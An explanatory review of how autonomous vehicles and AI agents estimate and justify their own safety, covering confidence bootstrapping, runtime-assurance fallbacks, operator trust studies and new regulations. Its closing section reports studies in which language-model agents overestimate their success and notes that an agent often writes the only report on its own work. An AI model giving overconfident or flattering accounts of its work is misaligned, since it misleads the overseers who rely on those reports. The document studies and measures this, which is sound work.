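*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies systems that use calibration to set their own safety margins. New margins change how the vehicles move, which changes the errors the margins are supposed to cover, so the original guarantee may no longer hold. The paper's method therefore allows for the shift in errors that each update can cause.

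## How can a system be used, and changed, while confidence in it is limited?

If nobody can show before release that a vehicle's failure rate is low enough, its operator can still make a smaller claim, such as that the fleet will probably get through the next three months without an accident. If the fleet does, the longer record supports a larger claim. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this confidence bootstrapping and calculates how much further operation an accident-free record can support.

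### How far a clean record reaches

They start from the probability *P* that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, meaning any event the operator wants to rule out. If a fleet has made *T* trips without a mishap and will make *kT* more, the chance of at least one mishap in those further trips is at most

$$\max_{0<s<1}\ \frac{(1-P)\,(s - s^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)\,s}$$

Here *s* is the probability that a faulty system would have completed the first *T* trips without a mishap. Nobody knows *s*, so the method uses the value that gives the highest risk. A fault that shows up often would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very rare one would probably cause none on the next trips either. The risk is therefore highest for a fault between these extremes.

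With *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5, the worst value of *s* is about 0.69. The clean record then lowers the probability of a fault from 8% to 5.7%, and a fault would have an 84% chance of causing a mishap over the next stretch. Multiplying the two gives a 4.8% risk of a mishap, so an operator who requires 95% confidence can run the fleet for five times as long as it has already run. With *P* = 0.82, a clean record supports only as much further operation as the fleet has already completed, and with *P* = 0.5 only a fifth of that.

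Suppose a city wants to expand its hospital shuttle fleet from two to twenty. It is 92% confident that the shuttle has no dangerous design fault, requires 95% confidence in each quarter, and reviews the fleet every three months.

| Quarter | Record so far (shuttle-months) | Further operation supported | Largest fleet for the quarter | Fleet chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | – | 2, with attendants |
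| 2 | 6 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 84 | 420 | 140 | 20 |

The shuttles have no record in the first quarter, so their worst-case risk is the full 8% and they miss the requirement. The city therefore puts an attendant with a brake on board, and counts every mishap the attendant prevents as if it had happened. By the fourth quarter, the record supports 21 more months of operation for all 20 shuttles. The city could have expanded the fleet faster, to 10 shuttles and then 60, but the operation supported by the record would then have run out on the last day of each quarter.

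For a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles every month, total operation increases with the square of time. If *t* is the time since production began, the record supports a further

$$(\sqrt{k+1} - 1)\,t$$

or about 1.45*t* when *k* = 5. This doesn't depend on the production rate, as long as the rate stays the same. If production quadruples after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

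In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a pilot runs five closed-site vehicles for 24 months, and a factory then adds ten a month. The 120 vehicle-months of pilot operation support confidence in 600 more, which the growing fleet would use up in about 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the evidence always supports at least another 15.4 months of operation.

The second example is a car for public roads, which is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults. The assessor is instead 80% confident that it causes at most one accident per 100 million km, and requires 90% confidence in an accident-free test period, which gives *k* = 3. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. With *k* = 3, those 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, or 4.3 months for nine cars. Treating the low accident rate as zero is acceptable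 here because even 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km each would add a risk of only about 1%, but it would not be acceptable for a large commercial fleet.

### From aircraft to cars

The method builds on work by Strigini and Povyakalo from 2013. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) used the same idea in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* to explain how aircraft certification works. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, which may be 100 million to a billion flights, but certification may follow only about 1,000 test flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that the evidence needs to cover only the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

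The numbers are plausible. With *k* = 5, 1,000 test flights support 5,000 more. Ten aircraft making three flights a day each would complete those in five and a half months. But Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it convincing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out that gradual release is usual but isn't part of formal certification.

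Bootstrapping also has strict conditions. Future trips have to resemble past ones, and one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will drive. Mishaps on different trips also have to be independent, and they aren't if the same fog affects every shuttle. A single mishap reduces the probability that the system has no faults to zero, so all the accumulated confidence is lost. Bishop and colleagues defend this loss of confidence for early operation, because a serious accident within the first 100,000 km would be a strong alarm signal for a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million km. A large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and then it needs a different method.

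### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A safety case might conclude that the probability of a mishap is one in ten million per trip. The argument behind that figure could contain a mistake, such as a hazard nobody thought of. Strigini (2025) considers someone who is 90% confident in the argument and thinks the probability could be as high as one in 100 if the argument is wrong:

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

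This person should assume a risk of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of this risk comes from the second term. Improving the claimed probability to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference, whereas raising confidence in the argument from 90% to 99% would cut the risk to one in 10,000.

One in 100 may be realistic even for a carefully checked system, since Bishop and colleagues cite worse cases. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same argument about particle colliders, noting that experts at the time missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider.

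Safe operation lowers the figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived the worst case after *n* trips without a mishap. With a claimed probability *y* and a doubt *x* about the claim, it is

$$\max_{z}\ \frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-x)\,(1-y)^n + x\,(1-z)^n}$$

where *z* is the true probability of a mishap if the claim is wrong. For Strigini's example, with *z* no higher than one in 100, this gives:

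| Trips without a mishap | Worst-case risk on the next trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

After about a hundred trips, making ten times as many cuts the risk nearly tenfold. The risk approaches one in ten million but never drops below it, because the assessor has stated no belief in a lower risk. In practice, surprises and near misses should count against the record, as mishaps do.

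A second way to lower the figure is a backup claim. Strigini points out that safety analyses often contain material that could support a weaker claim, such as one in 10,000, even if the main one fails. If the assessor is 90% confident in that backup claim, the overall risk before any operation is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times (0.9 \times 10^{-4} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

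or about a ninth of what it was. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, recommend chains of such claims. The 90% has to hold in the cases where the main claim is wrong, though. If the shuttle's main claim and its backup both assume that the detector works in fog, the same mistake defeats both.

In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, supported a failure probability of one in 10,000. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler protection system that used no software. After the regulator licensed the reactor, extensive testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

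### Carrying evidence over to a new version or a new place

Self-driving cars get new software and move to new cities, and after each change it is unclear how much their earlier safety record still applies. Some safety claims cover future changes from the start. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case whose main claim is that a company's coding agent, including any updates to it, has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Such a claim needs an argument that the updates won't make the agent worse.

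Zhao and colleagues calculated how much that argument matters for a car. In their example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. That is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, given 90% prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than they are. The company then releases a new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
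|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last row looks absurd. The new version needs far more driving than the old one did, although the assessor thinks that it is probably at least as safe and has the old record as well. The explanation lies in the worst case that the method has to allow for, which divides the prior probability among three possibilities:

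| Possibility | With 99% confidence | With 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the target | 89% | 70% |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 1% | 20% |

The old version's record is evidence against the second possibility but not the third, because an almost perfect old version would also have a clean record. Only driving the new version can provide evidence against the third.

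The new version also starts with less support, since the assessor's stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence that it meets the target, compared with 90% for the old version. If the assessor had 70% prior confidence in a car with no earlier record, it would need 194 million miles, so the old record helps, but not much. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the old record cuts the requirement from 79 million miles to 19 million. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, such as equally thorough verification, could ignore the old record and require 69 million miles.

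Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, studied assessors who have such grounds for both versions, or for the same car in two cities. In one of their cases, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its target in each city and 95% confident that the new city is no worse. Their formula gives the following requirements for 95% confidence in a rate of at most one death per 100 million miles:

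| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

After about 460 million miles, more safe driving in the old city makes the requirement stricter. In the worst case, such a good record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city, and the car can do worse in the new city only if that is true. Salako and colleagues agree that it would not be sensible to believe a car is bad in one city because it is excellent in another. They treat the result as a sign that the assessor has probably left something out of the stated beliefs.

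The belief that engineers can justifiably add to the old version's record depends on the change. If they add an independent monitor that can only apply the brakes, and unnecessary braking is harmless, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. It should therefore be no worse than the old version, however good that version was, and stating this belief makes the old record more useful. There is no such guarantee for a retrained neural network, because it can lose abilities that the old one had. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result.

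A change of season can also be treated like a change of place. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their invented example, 14% of winter situations are difficult but only 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. Evidence transfers less well from summer to winter. A shuttle's perfect summer record is weak evidence of its safety in November, because hardly anyone could justify high confidence that fog is no worse than sunshine.

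A repair after a failure is a change too. Starting the test again from zero discards the failure as well as the successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes Littlewood and Wright's 1997 result that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Suppose engineers start with a uniform prior and want 95% confidence that a system will handle its next 100 tasks. The system handles 500 tasks, then fails once and is repaired. After the repair, the engineers would need 1,899 successes if they started again, but 3,348 if they kept the record.

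### Who bears the risk?

Bootstrapping limits the risk of each step, but most of the people exposed to that risk never agreed to it. A pedestrian outside the hospital helps build the shuttle's record by crossing the road. The first people to encounter the shuttles also face the most uncertainty. In Strigini's example, the worst-case risk is 250 times as high on the first trip as it is after 10,000 safe trips.

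The method also gives a company a strong reason to blame a mishap on bad luck or another driver, because one mishap can undo years of accumulated confidence. It works only if someone without that incentive decides what counts as a mishap.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty as unavoidable because only large-scale use can remove it. They imagine a company that has collected 100 million miles of road data for its simulations. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If there are fifty kinds of event this rare, about eighteen will be missing, and together those will occur about once every 5 million miles. But if the cars would prevent deaths that human drivers cause, waiting to deploy them would let those deaths happen.

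They therefore propose that a company may deploy a car when it has good reason to expect acceptable safety, even if the uncertainty is still large, on four conditions:

- It has done as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is reasonably practicable.
- It has followed established engineering standards, and avoided known bad practice where standards are still developing, as in machine learning.
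- It monitors operation through safety performance indicators, and responds to every incident and near miss without waiting for a pattern of crashes.
- It has a strong and open safety culture.

The conditions do not allow a company to set low standards at release on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs, or to neglect ordinary software engineering on the grounds that machine learning is immature. They also do not allow it to release a car it suspects is unacceptably dangerous and then wait for fatal crashes to confirm the suspicion.

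This is a reasonable answer to the charge of recklessness, but "expect acceptable safety" is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the expected risk includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong. In Strigini's example, that chance accounts for nearly all of the expected risk, so a company that took its expectation straight from the safety case would leave out most of it.

Koopman and Wagner also set no limit on how many people a company may expose to risk while the uncertainty is large. Bootstrapping can set one by tying the size of the fleet to its record so far. A regulator could combine the two approaches by approving a fixed amount of operation at a time, and extending it only after checking both the near-miss reports and the accident count. The pedestrians would still have no choice, but this would limit how many of them the vehicles could harm before someone noticed a mistake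 in the safety argument.

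## What should happen when confidence falls, and who should be told?

A limit on fleet size controls risk over months, but on a single trip a vehicle has to react to falling confidence within seconds, and warning a person may not be enough. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An audio warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover, but neither helped. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

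*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce designs in which a simple mechanism overrides a controller that engineers can't fully verify. The controller in the F-16 was a human pilot, but it can also be a neural network.

### A main controller, a checker and a fallback

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a main controller built for performance, a fallback controller built for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. On the shuttle, the main controller could be a neural network that drives smoothly through traffic, and the fallback could be a short program that brakes to a stop in its lane.

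The decision module has to act before anything unsafe happens. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from then on. One way to use them, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, is to repeat these steps many times a second:

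1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where the vehicle will be if it follows that command for one control step.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, from a state that passed the same check one step earlier.

Suppose the shuttle is driving at 25 km/h towards a parked van, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. It needs 11.5 m to stop and covers 0.7 m in one step, so it may hold its speed only while the van is at least 12.2 m away. If the main controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², the van has to be at least 12.8 m away, because the shuttle would end the step going faster. At 12.5 m, the module would let the shuttle hold its speed but not speed up.

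| Part | What engineers have to verify |
|---|---|
| Main controller | Nothing, as far as the guarantee is concerned |
| Sensors | Errors in distance and speed stay within the margin that the check allows |
| Decision module | It switches before the vehicle leaves the recoverable states, and switches back only when that is safe |
| Fallback | It keeps the vehicle safe from every recoverable state |

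The first row shows the main advantage. A company can retrain the neural network without repeating the safety proof, which avoids much of the difficulty of carrying evidence over to a new version. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee also depends on the other parts running correctly. If all three parts run on one computer and it crashes, the shuttle has no fallback.

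Even the fallback controller doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In designs like this, the vehicle always holds a complete escape plan that has already passed a safety check. If the fallback controller can't produce a safe new plan, the vehicle carries out the stored one. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the fallback too. Mehmood and colleagues did this to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

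None of this helps if the sensors miss the danger. When fog hides a pedestrian, the decision module calculates as if the road were empty and approves every command. Salako and Muhammad describe a version for cars in which the checker also examines intermediate results, such as the detected objects, and can reject a plan because of them. If a monitor reports low confidence in detections beyond 10 m, the decision module can treat everything beyond 10 m as a possible pedestrian. Falling confidence then lowers the speed limit instead of triggering an emergency stop. The shuttle can stop within 10 m only below about 23 km/h, and within 3 m only below about 11 km/h.

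### Where to set the threshold

Some decisions still depend on a probability. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) notes that a needless stop is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. The difference in harm determines how probable a collision must be before the system should stop.

Let *q* be the probability that the shuttle will hit someone unless it stops, and *M* the cost of a collision. Driving on has an expected cost of *qM*. Stopping costs *S* in delay, and with probability *s* it causes a collision of its own, for instance when a van runs into the back of the shuttle. Stopping is better when

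$$qM > S + sM \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{S}{M} + s$$

If the operator regards a collision as 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the thresholds are:

| Where the shuttle is | Probability that stopping causes a collision | Stop if prediction confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced lane | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Busy road | 0.001 | 0.9989 |
| Level crossing | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The calculation assumes that stopping always prevents the collision. If stopping works only half the time, *q* has to be twice as high. The calculation also treats all collisions as equally bad. Being hit by a train is much worse than being bumped by a van, so the threshold for stopping on the level crossing should be even higher, and a single threshold for the whole route would be wrong nearly everywhere.

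The first two thresholds are also too close to 1 to trust, because confirming a reading of 0.9999 would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. Engineers therefore tend to base thresholds on something more common than a collision. The taxiing aircraft slowed down or stopped when the probability of straying from the centreline reached 30%, and a Simplex design acts on distance and speed. These thresholds are far easier to test, but they prevent accidents only if the engineers are right about how straying leads to an overrun, or how quickly the brakes work.

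False alarms can also do more harm than a delay. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. To decide how late the system should act, they used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This seems a sensible way to set a threshold when people can switch the system off, since a more cautious setting protects nobody if it leads them to do so.

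### Switching back

A system with one threshold can switch back and forth when its readings hover near that threshold, which can wear out brakes and alarm passengers. Suppose the shuttle may drive at full speed if visibility is at least 60 m, and successive readings are 63, 59, 61, 58, 62, 59, 64, 68 and 72 m. With a single threshold at 60 m, the shuttle changes mode six times. If it slows down when visibility falls below 60 m but speeds up again only above 70 m, it changes mode twice. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

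A delay can serve the same purpose, but it should apply only when the shuttle is returning to normal driving. If the shuttle waits half a second to confirm a bad reading, it travels another 3.5 m towards any obstacle ahead, whereas waiting a minute to confirm that the fog has lifted only makes the trip longer.

Some systems stay in the fallback until they meet a separate release condition. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground, while other designs wait for a person to inspect the system and return control. Waiting for a person is safer if the fallback was caused by a broken sensor that happens to give good readings again. But if fog puts a whole fleet into fallback, waiting creates the kind of backlog that blocked San Francisco's intersections during the power cut.

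Another solution is to replace the switch with a filter, which can calculate the smallest change to the main controller's command that keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The shuttle then brakes gently at first and harder later. A filter needs more computing power and mathematics than a switch, which may be why simple switches remain popular on small systems.

### When stopping is the dangerous option

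An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to circle in a safe place. A spacecraft's might be to enter an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft. A car can stop almost anywhere, but the middle of an intersection or a fast road in fog is a bad place to stop.

Sometimes the fallback should not act. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. It also stays inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS can't protect the pilot while it is inactive, which is a good reason to display whether the fallback is active as well as the state of the aircraft.

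A system with several fallbacks can choose one that suits the situation. The shuttle could stop in its lane, pull into the next bay, or clear the level crossing before stopping. Each manoeuvre has its own set of recoverable states, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that the difficulty of describing these sets limits how well the switching can work. If engineers underestimate a set, the shuttle stops too often, and if they overestimate it, the shuttle may choose a manoeuvre it can't complete.

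Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. One modular design handles the most urgent threat first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace. A system that handles both threats together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs considerably more to develop.

A popular rule for choosing among several manoeuvres is to wait until only one still works before acting. This keeps interventions rare, but it leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails. The rule makes sense for a fighter pilot who dislikes interference, but passengers on a hospital shuttle would probably accept some unnecessary braking to keep a backup manoeuvre available.

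### What an operator does with the number

At 25 km/h, the shuttle covers about 35 m in the five seconds that a remote operator might need to look at the screen and decide. The shuttle therefore has to slow down without waiting for the operator, who then decides what happens next, such as whether to let it continue or to take control.

Several experiments have tested whether a robot's estimate of its own abilities improves such decisions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarises one in which 255 people recruited online supervised a simulated delivery robot that had to evade a pursuer. For each delivery, they saw a map and chose whether to let the robot go. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the pursuer caught the robot and a little if they cancelled. Some participants also saw a rating of the likely outcome, a rating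 of the robot's planning software, or both. Those who saw both completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small increase in trust appropriate, because the task was difficult and the robot often had good reason to be unsure.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 online participants to guide a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Before each trip, the robot's software simulated 100 attempts and summarised the results as a confidence level from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received random levels instead.

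The accurate reports significantly reduced failures compared with no report (a moderate effect, 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). But participants who saw reports also abandoned more trips, so some of the avoided failures were probably cancellations instead of successes. Participants' reported trust didn't rise significantly. It depended much more on how well the robot drove, which changed trust by about one standard deviation.

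The most worrying result is that participants tended to follow the reports whether they were accurate or not. An overconfident monitor could therefore do more harm with an operator than without one, because the operator might stop looking for danger. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a robot's high self-confidence does not prove it is competent, since its software bases the assessment largely on its own model of the task. They recommend checking the assessments against actual results.

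The labels can also mislead, because the score behind them reflects both the probability of success and how far each outcome lies from the target. Suppose two robots each have a 90% chance of finishing within a minute, but when they are late, one is late by a second and the other by an hour. The robot that runs an hour late would get a lower score. That difference may be useful to know, but an operator who sees "fair confidence" can't tell whether failure is likely or whether it is unlikely but would be severe.

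A report made before a trip also goes out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the software compares each observation with its predictions by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes less likely than the one observed. If it gave a robot a 70% chance of being on schedule, 25% of being slightly late and 5% of being very late, and the robot is slightly late, the result is 0.05. When the result falls below a threshold, the software runs new simulations and reports a new confidence level. The method worked in simulation and on a real robot, but the researchers only demonstrated its use with a human supervisor, so it is not yet known whether these updates improve decisions.

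Handing control to a person helps only if the person does better than the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, about the same as experts (6.8), while people with some experience averaged 4.2. In some scenarios, the novices did worse than the robot did alone. Only 19 people gave ratings, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that companies should test their operators' judgement as carefully as they test their monitors.

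Pedestrians might also want to know whether a car has detected them. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) showed people a car that displayed its confidence, and they trusted it more when the figure was high. In interviews, 12 participants thought a car that communicated its uncertainty would earn more trust, while eight thought the opposite. One said a figure like 20% made them question the car's actions. Someone about to cross needs to know whether the car will stop, which a percentage next to the words "Pedestrian Detected" doesn't tell them.

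### What a fleet manager can see

A fleet manager has more time than an operator and can look for patterns. Suppose the twenty shuttles together switch to their fallback twice a day on average. If the switches are independent, six or more will occur by chance on about six days a year, and nine or more on about one day in twelve years. The manager could investigate any day with six or more and suspend the service if the count reaches nine. A cluster at one bus stop may point to a new hedge that blocks the sensors, while a cluster at one hour may point to fog.

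To investigate, the manager needs a record of every decision the checker made, including decisions not to intervene. With a list of alarms alone, nobody can check how often a reading of 0.99 was followed by a safe outcome. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for each of these decisions. This is a lot of data, but a large American field test of connected vehicles continuously recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, along with video.

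### What the rules require

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two forms, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each country has to start its own process to adopt all or part of a Global Technical Regulation, according to a notice in the US Federal Register. But a UN Regulation takes effect on a fixed date in every participating country that hasn't objected or opted out, under the procedure the United Nations (2026) quotes. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date.

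The global regulation requires a safety management system and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, in addition to the safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The safety management system must cover the vehicle's whole life and pass an audit, according to UN News. Neither summary lists a confidence figure among what manufacturers must report.

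The reporting rules are likely to change. The working group's plans, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, list in-service reporting, data storage and safety cases among the provisions that need amendment or improvement. They also list remote assistance among the subjects the original rules left out, although a remote assistant usually has to deal with a stopped car. GlobalAutoRegs also lists safety performance indicators on the agenda of a later meeting, and the final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

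Other rules and standards also concern incidents, performance and design, not the confidence that a vehicle's software calculates. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since August 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include reports from manufacturers on safety-relevant events in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 obliges the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information. In the United States, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes, and amended the order in 2025. ASTM's standard F3269 covers how monitors and recovery functions should fit together in unmanned aircraft.

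There are good reasons not to require a confidence figure on its own. Companies define the event they are predicting differently, so one car's 0.999 for the next ten seconds can't be compared with another's 0.999 for a whole trip. A company could also raise its figure by making the monitor less cautious, and calibration tests might not reveal this when accidents are rare.

Confidence readings from the minute before each incident would be more useful to a regulator. When the Waymo car drove into the flooded road in April 2026, its software had detected the water and slowed the car. The engineers need a better monitor if the recorded confidence was high, or a different threshold if it was low and the car drove on anyway.

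## Can AI agents built on language models judge their own safety?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or sending emails, and receives each result before choosing the next. Its assessments of its own safety are harder to check than a self-driving car's. If the car's software reports high confidence and the car then hits something, the mistake is visible in the log.

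Suppose the hospital asks such an agent to repair the website where patients book the shuttle. The shuttle drives one route, but people can ask the agent to do almost anything, so it's hard to write an operational design domain for it. Engineers can define harm for the shuttle as hitting someone, but the agent might delete next week's bookings, publish patients' addresses or email the wrong clinic, and nobody could list every such harm in advance. A monitor also has no equivalent of braking distance with which to calculate whether the agent's next action is safe. And the agent usually writes the report on its own repair, which may be all that the hospital reads.

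Estimates of success are easier to test for agents than for vehicles, because engineers can restore a copy of the website, run the agent a hundred times and count its successes.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the probability of success at several points.

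| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to predict failure. They rose again when the model reviewed the finished code. Before one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly warned that the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After reviewing a plausible-looking solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

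Newer models have replaced all three, and a model that solves more tasks would have a smaller gap even if its estimates stayed the same.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their confidence after every action on 499 programming tasks. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in the other experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and asked for confidence in different ways, so it would be unwise to expect confidence always to rise or always to fall during a run.

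Overconfidence also cost the models money in a simulated market. Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models had even odds of succeeding at each one. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures, accepted fewer contracts and earned more. But every model still predicted success more than half the time. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so better estimates would have helped more than better decision rules.

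### What improves the estimates

One remedy is to ask the model to look for bugs before it gives a probability. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but more than doubled the cost of each review. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally on good and bad solutions, so the bug search did little to help distinguish them. Correcting the estimates it made without the bug search against past results reduced the error to 0.01, but the corrected estimates were still poor at telling good solutions from bad ones. For the other two models, the bug search lowered estimates more on bad solutions, which is more useful, though 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

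Past results can also hide errors that depend on the stage of the run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent look up the answers to 300 questions. Its estimates of success were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. Applying the same correction to every step cut the average error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. In a repeat of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probabilities had a worse Brier score than a baseline that used only the step number.

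Even if an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, the chance that every step is right also depends on whether errors tend to occur together, as with the assumptions behind a safety proof. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore evaluates whole runs in three ways, using the confidence of the last step, the average across all steps, and the lowest of any step.

An agent's confidence also depends on its tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verifying results kept their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. A test gives a definite result, but a search can turn up plausible support for a wrong answer.

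A more ambitious approach is to train the agent on its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, the model outputs an action and a probability *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. Part of its reward is

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance of success is 20%. Reporting 0.9 earns 0.35 on average, while reporting 0.2 earns 0.84, and no other report earns more.

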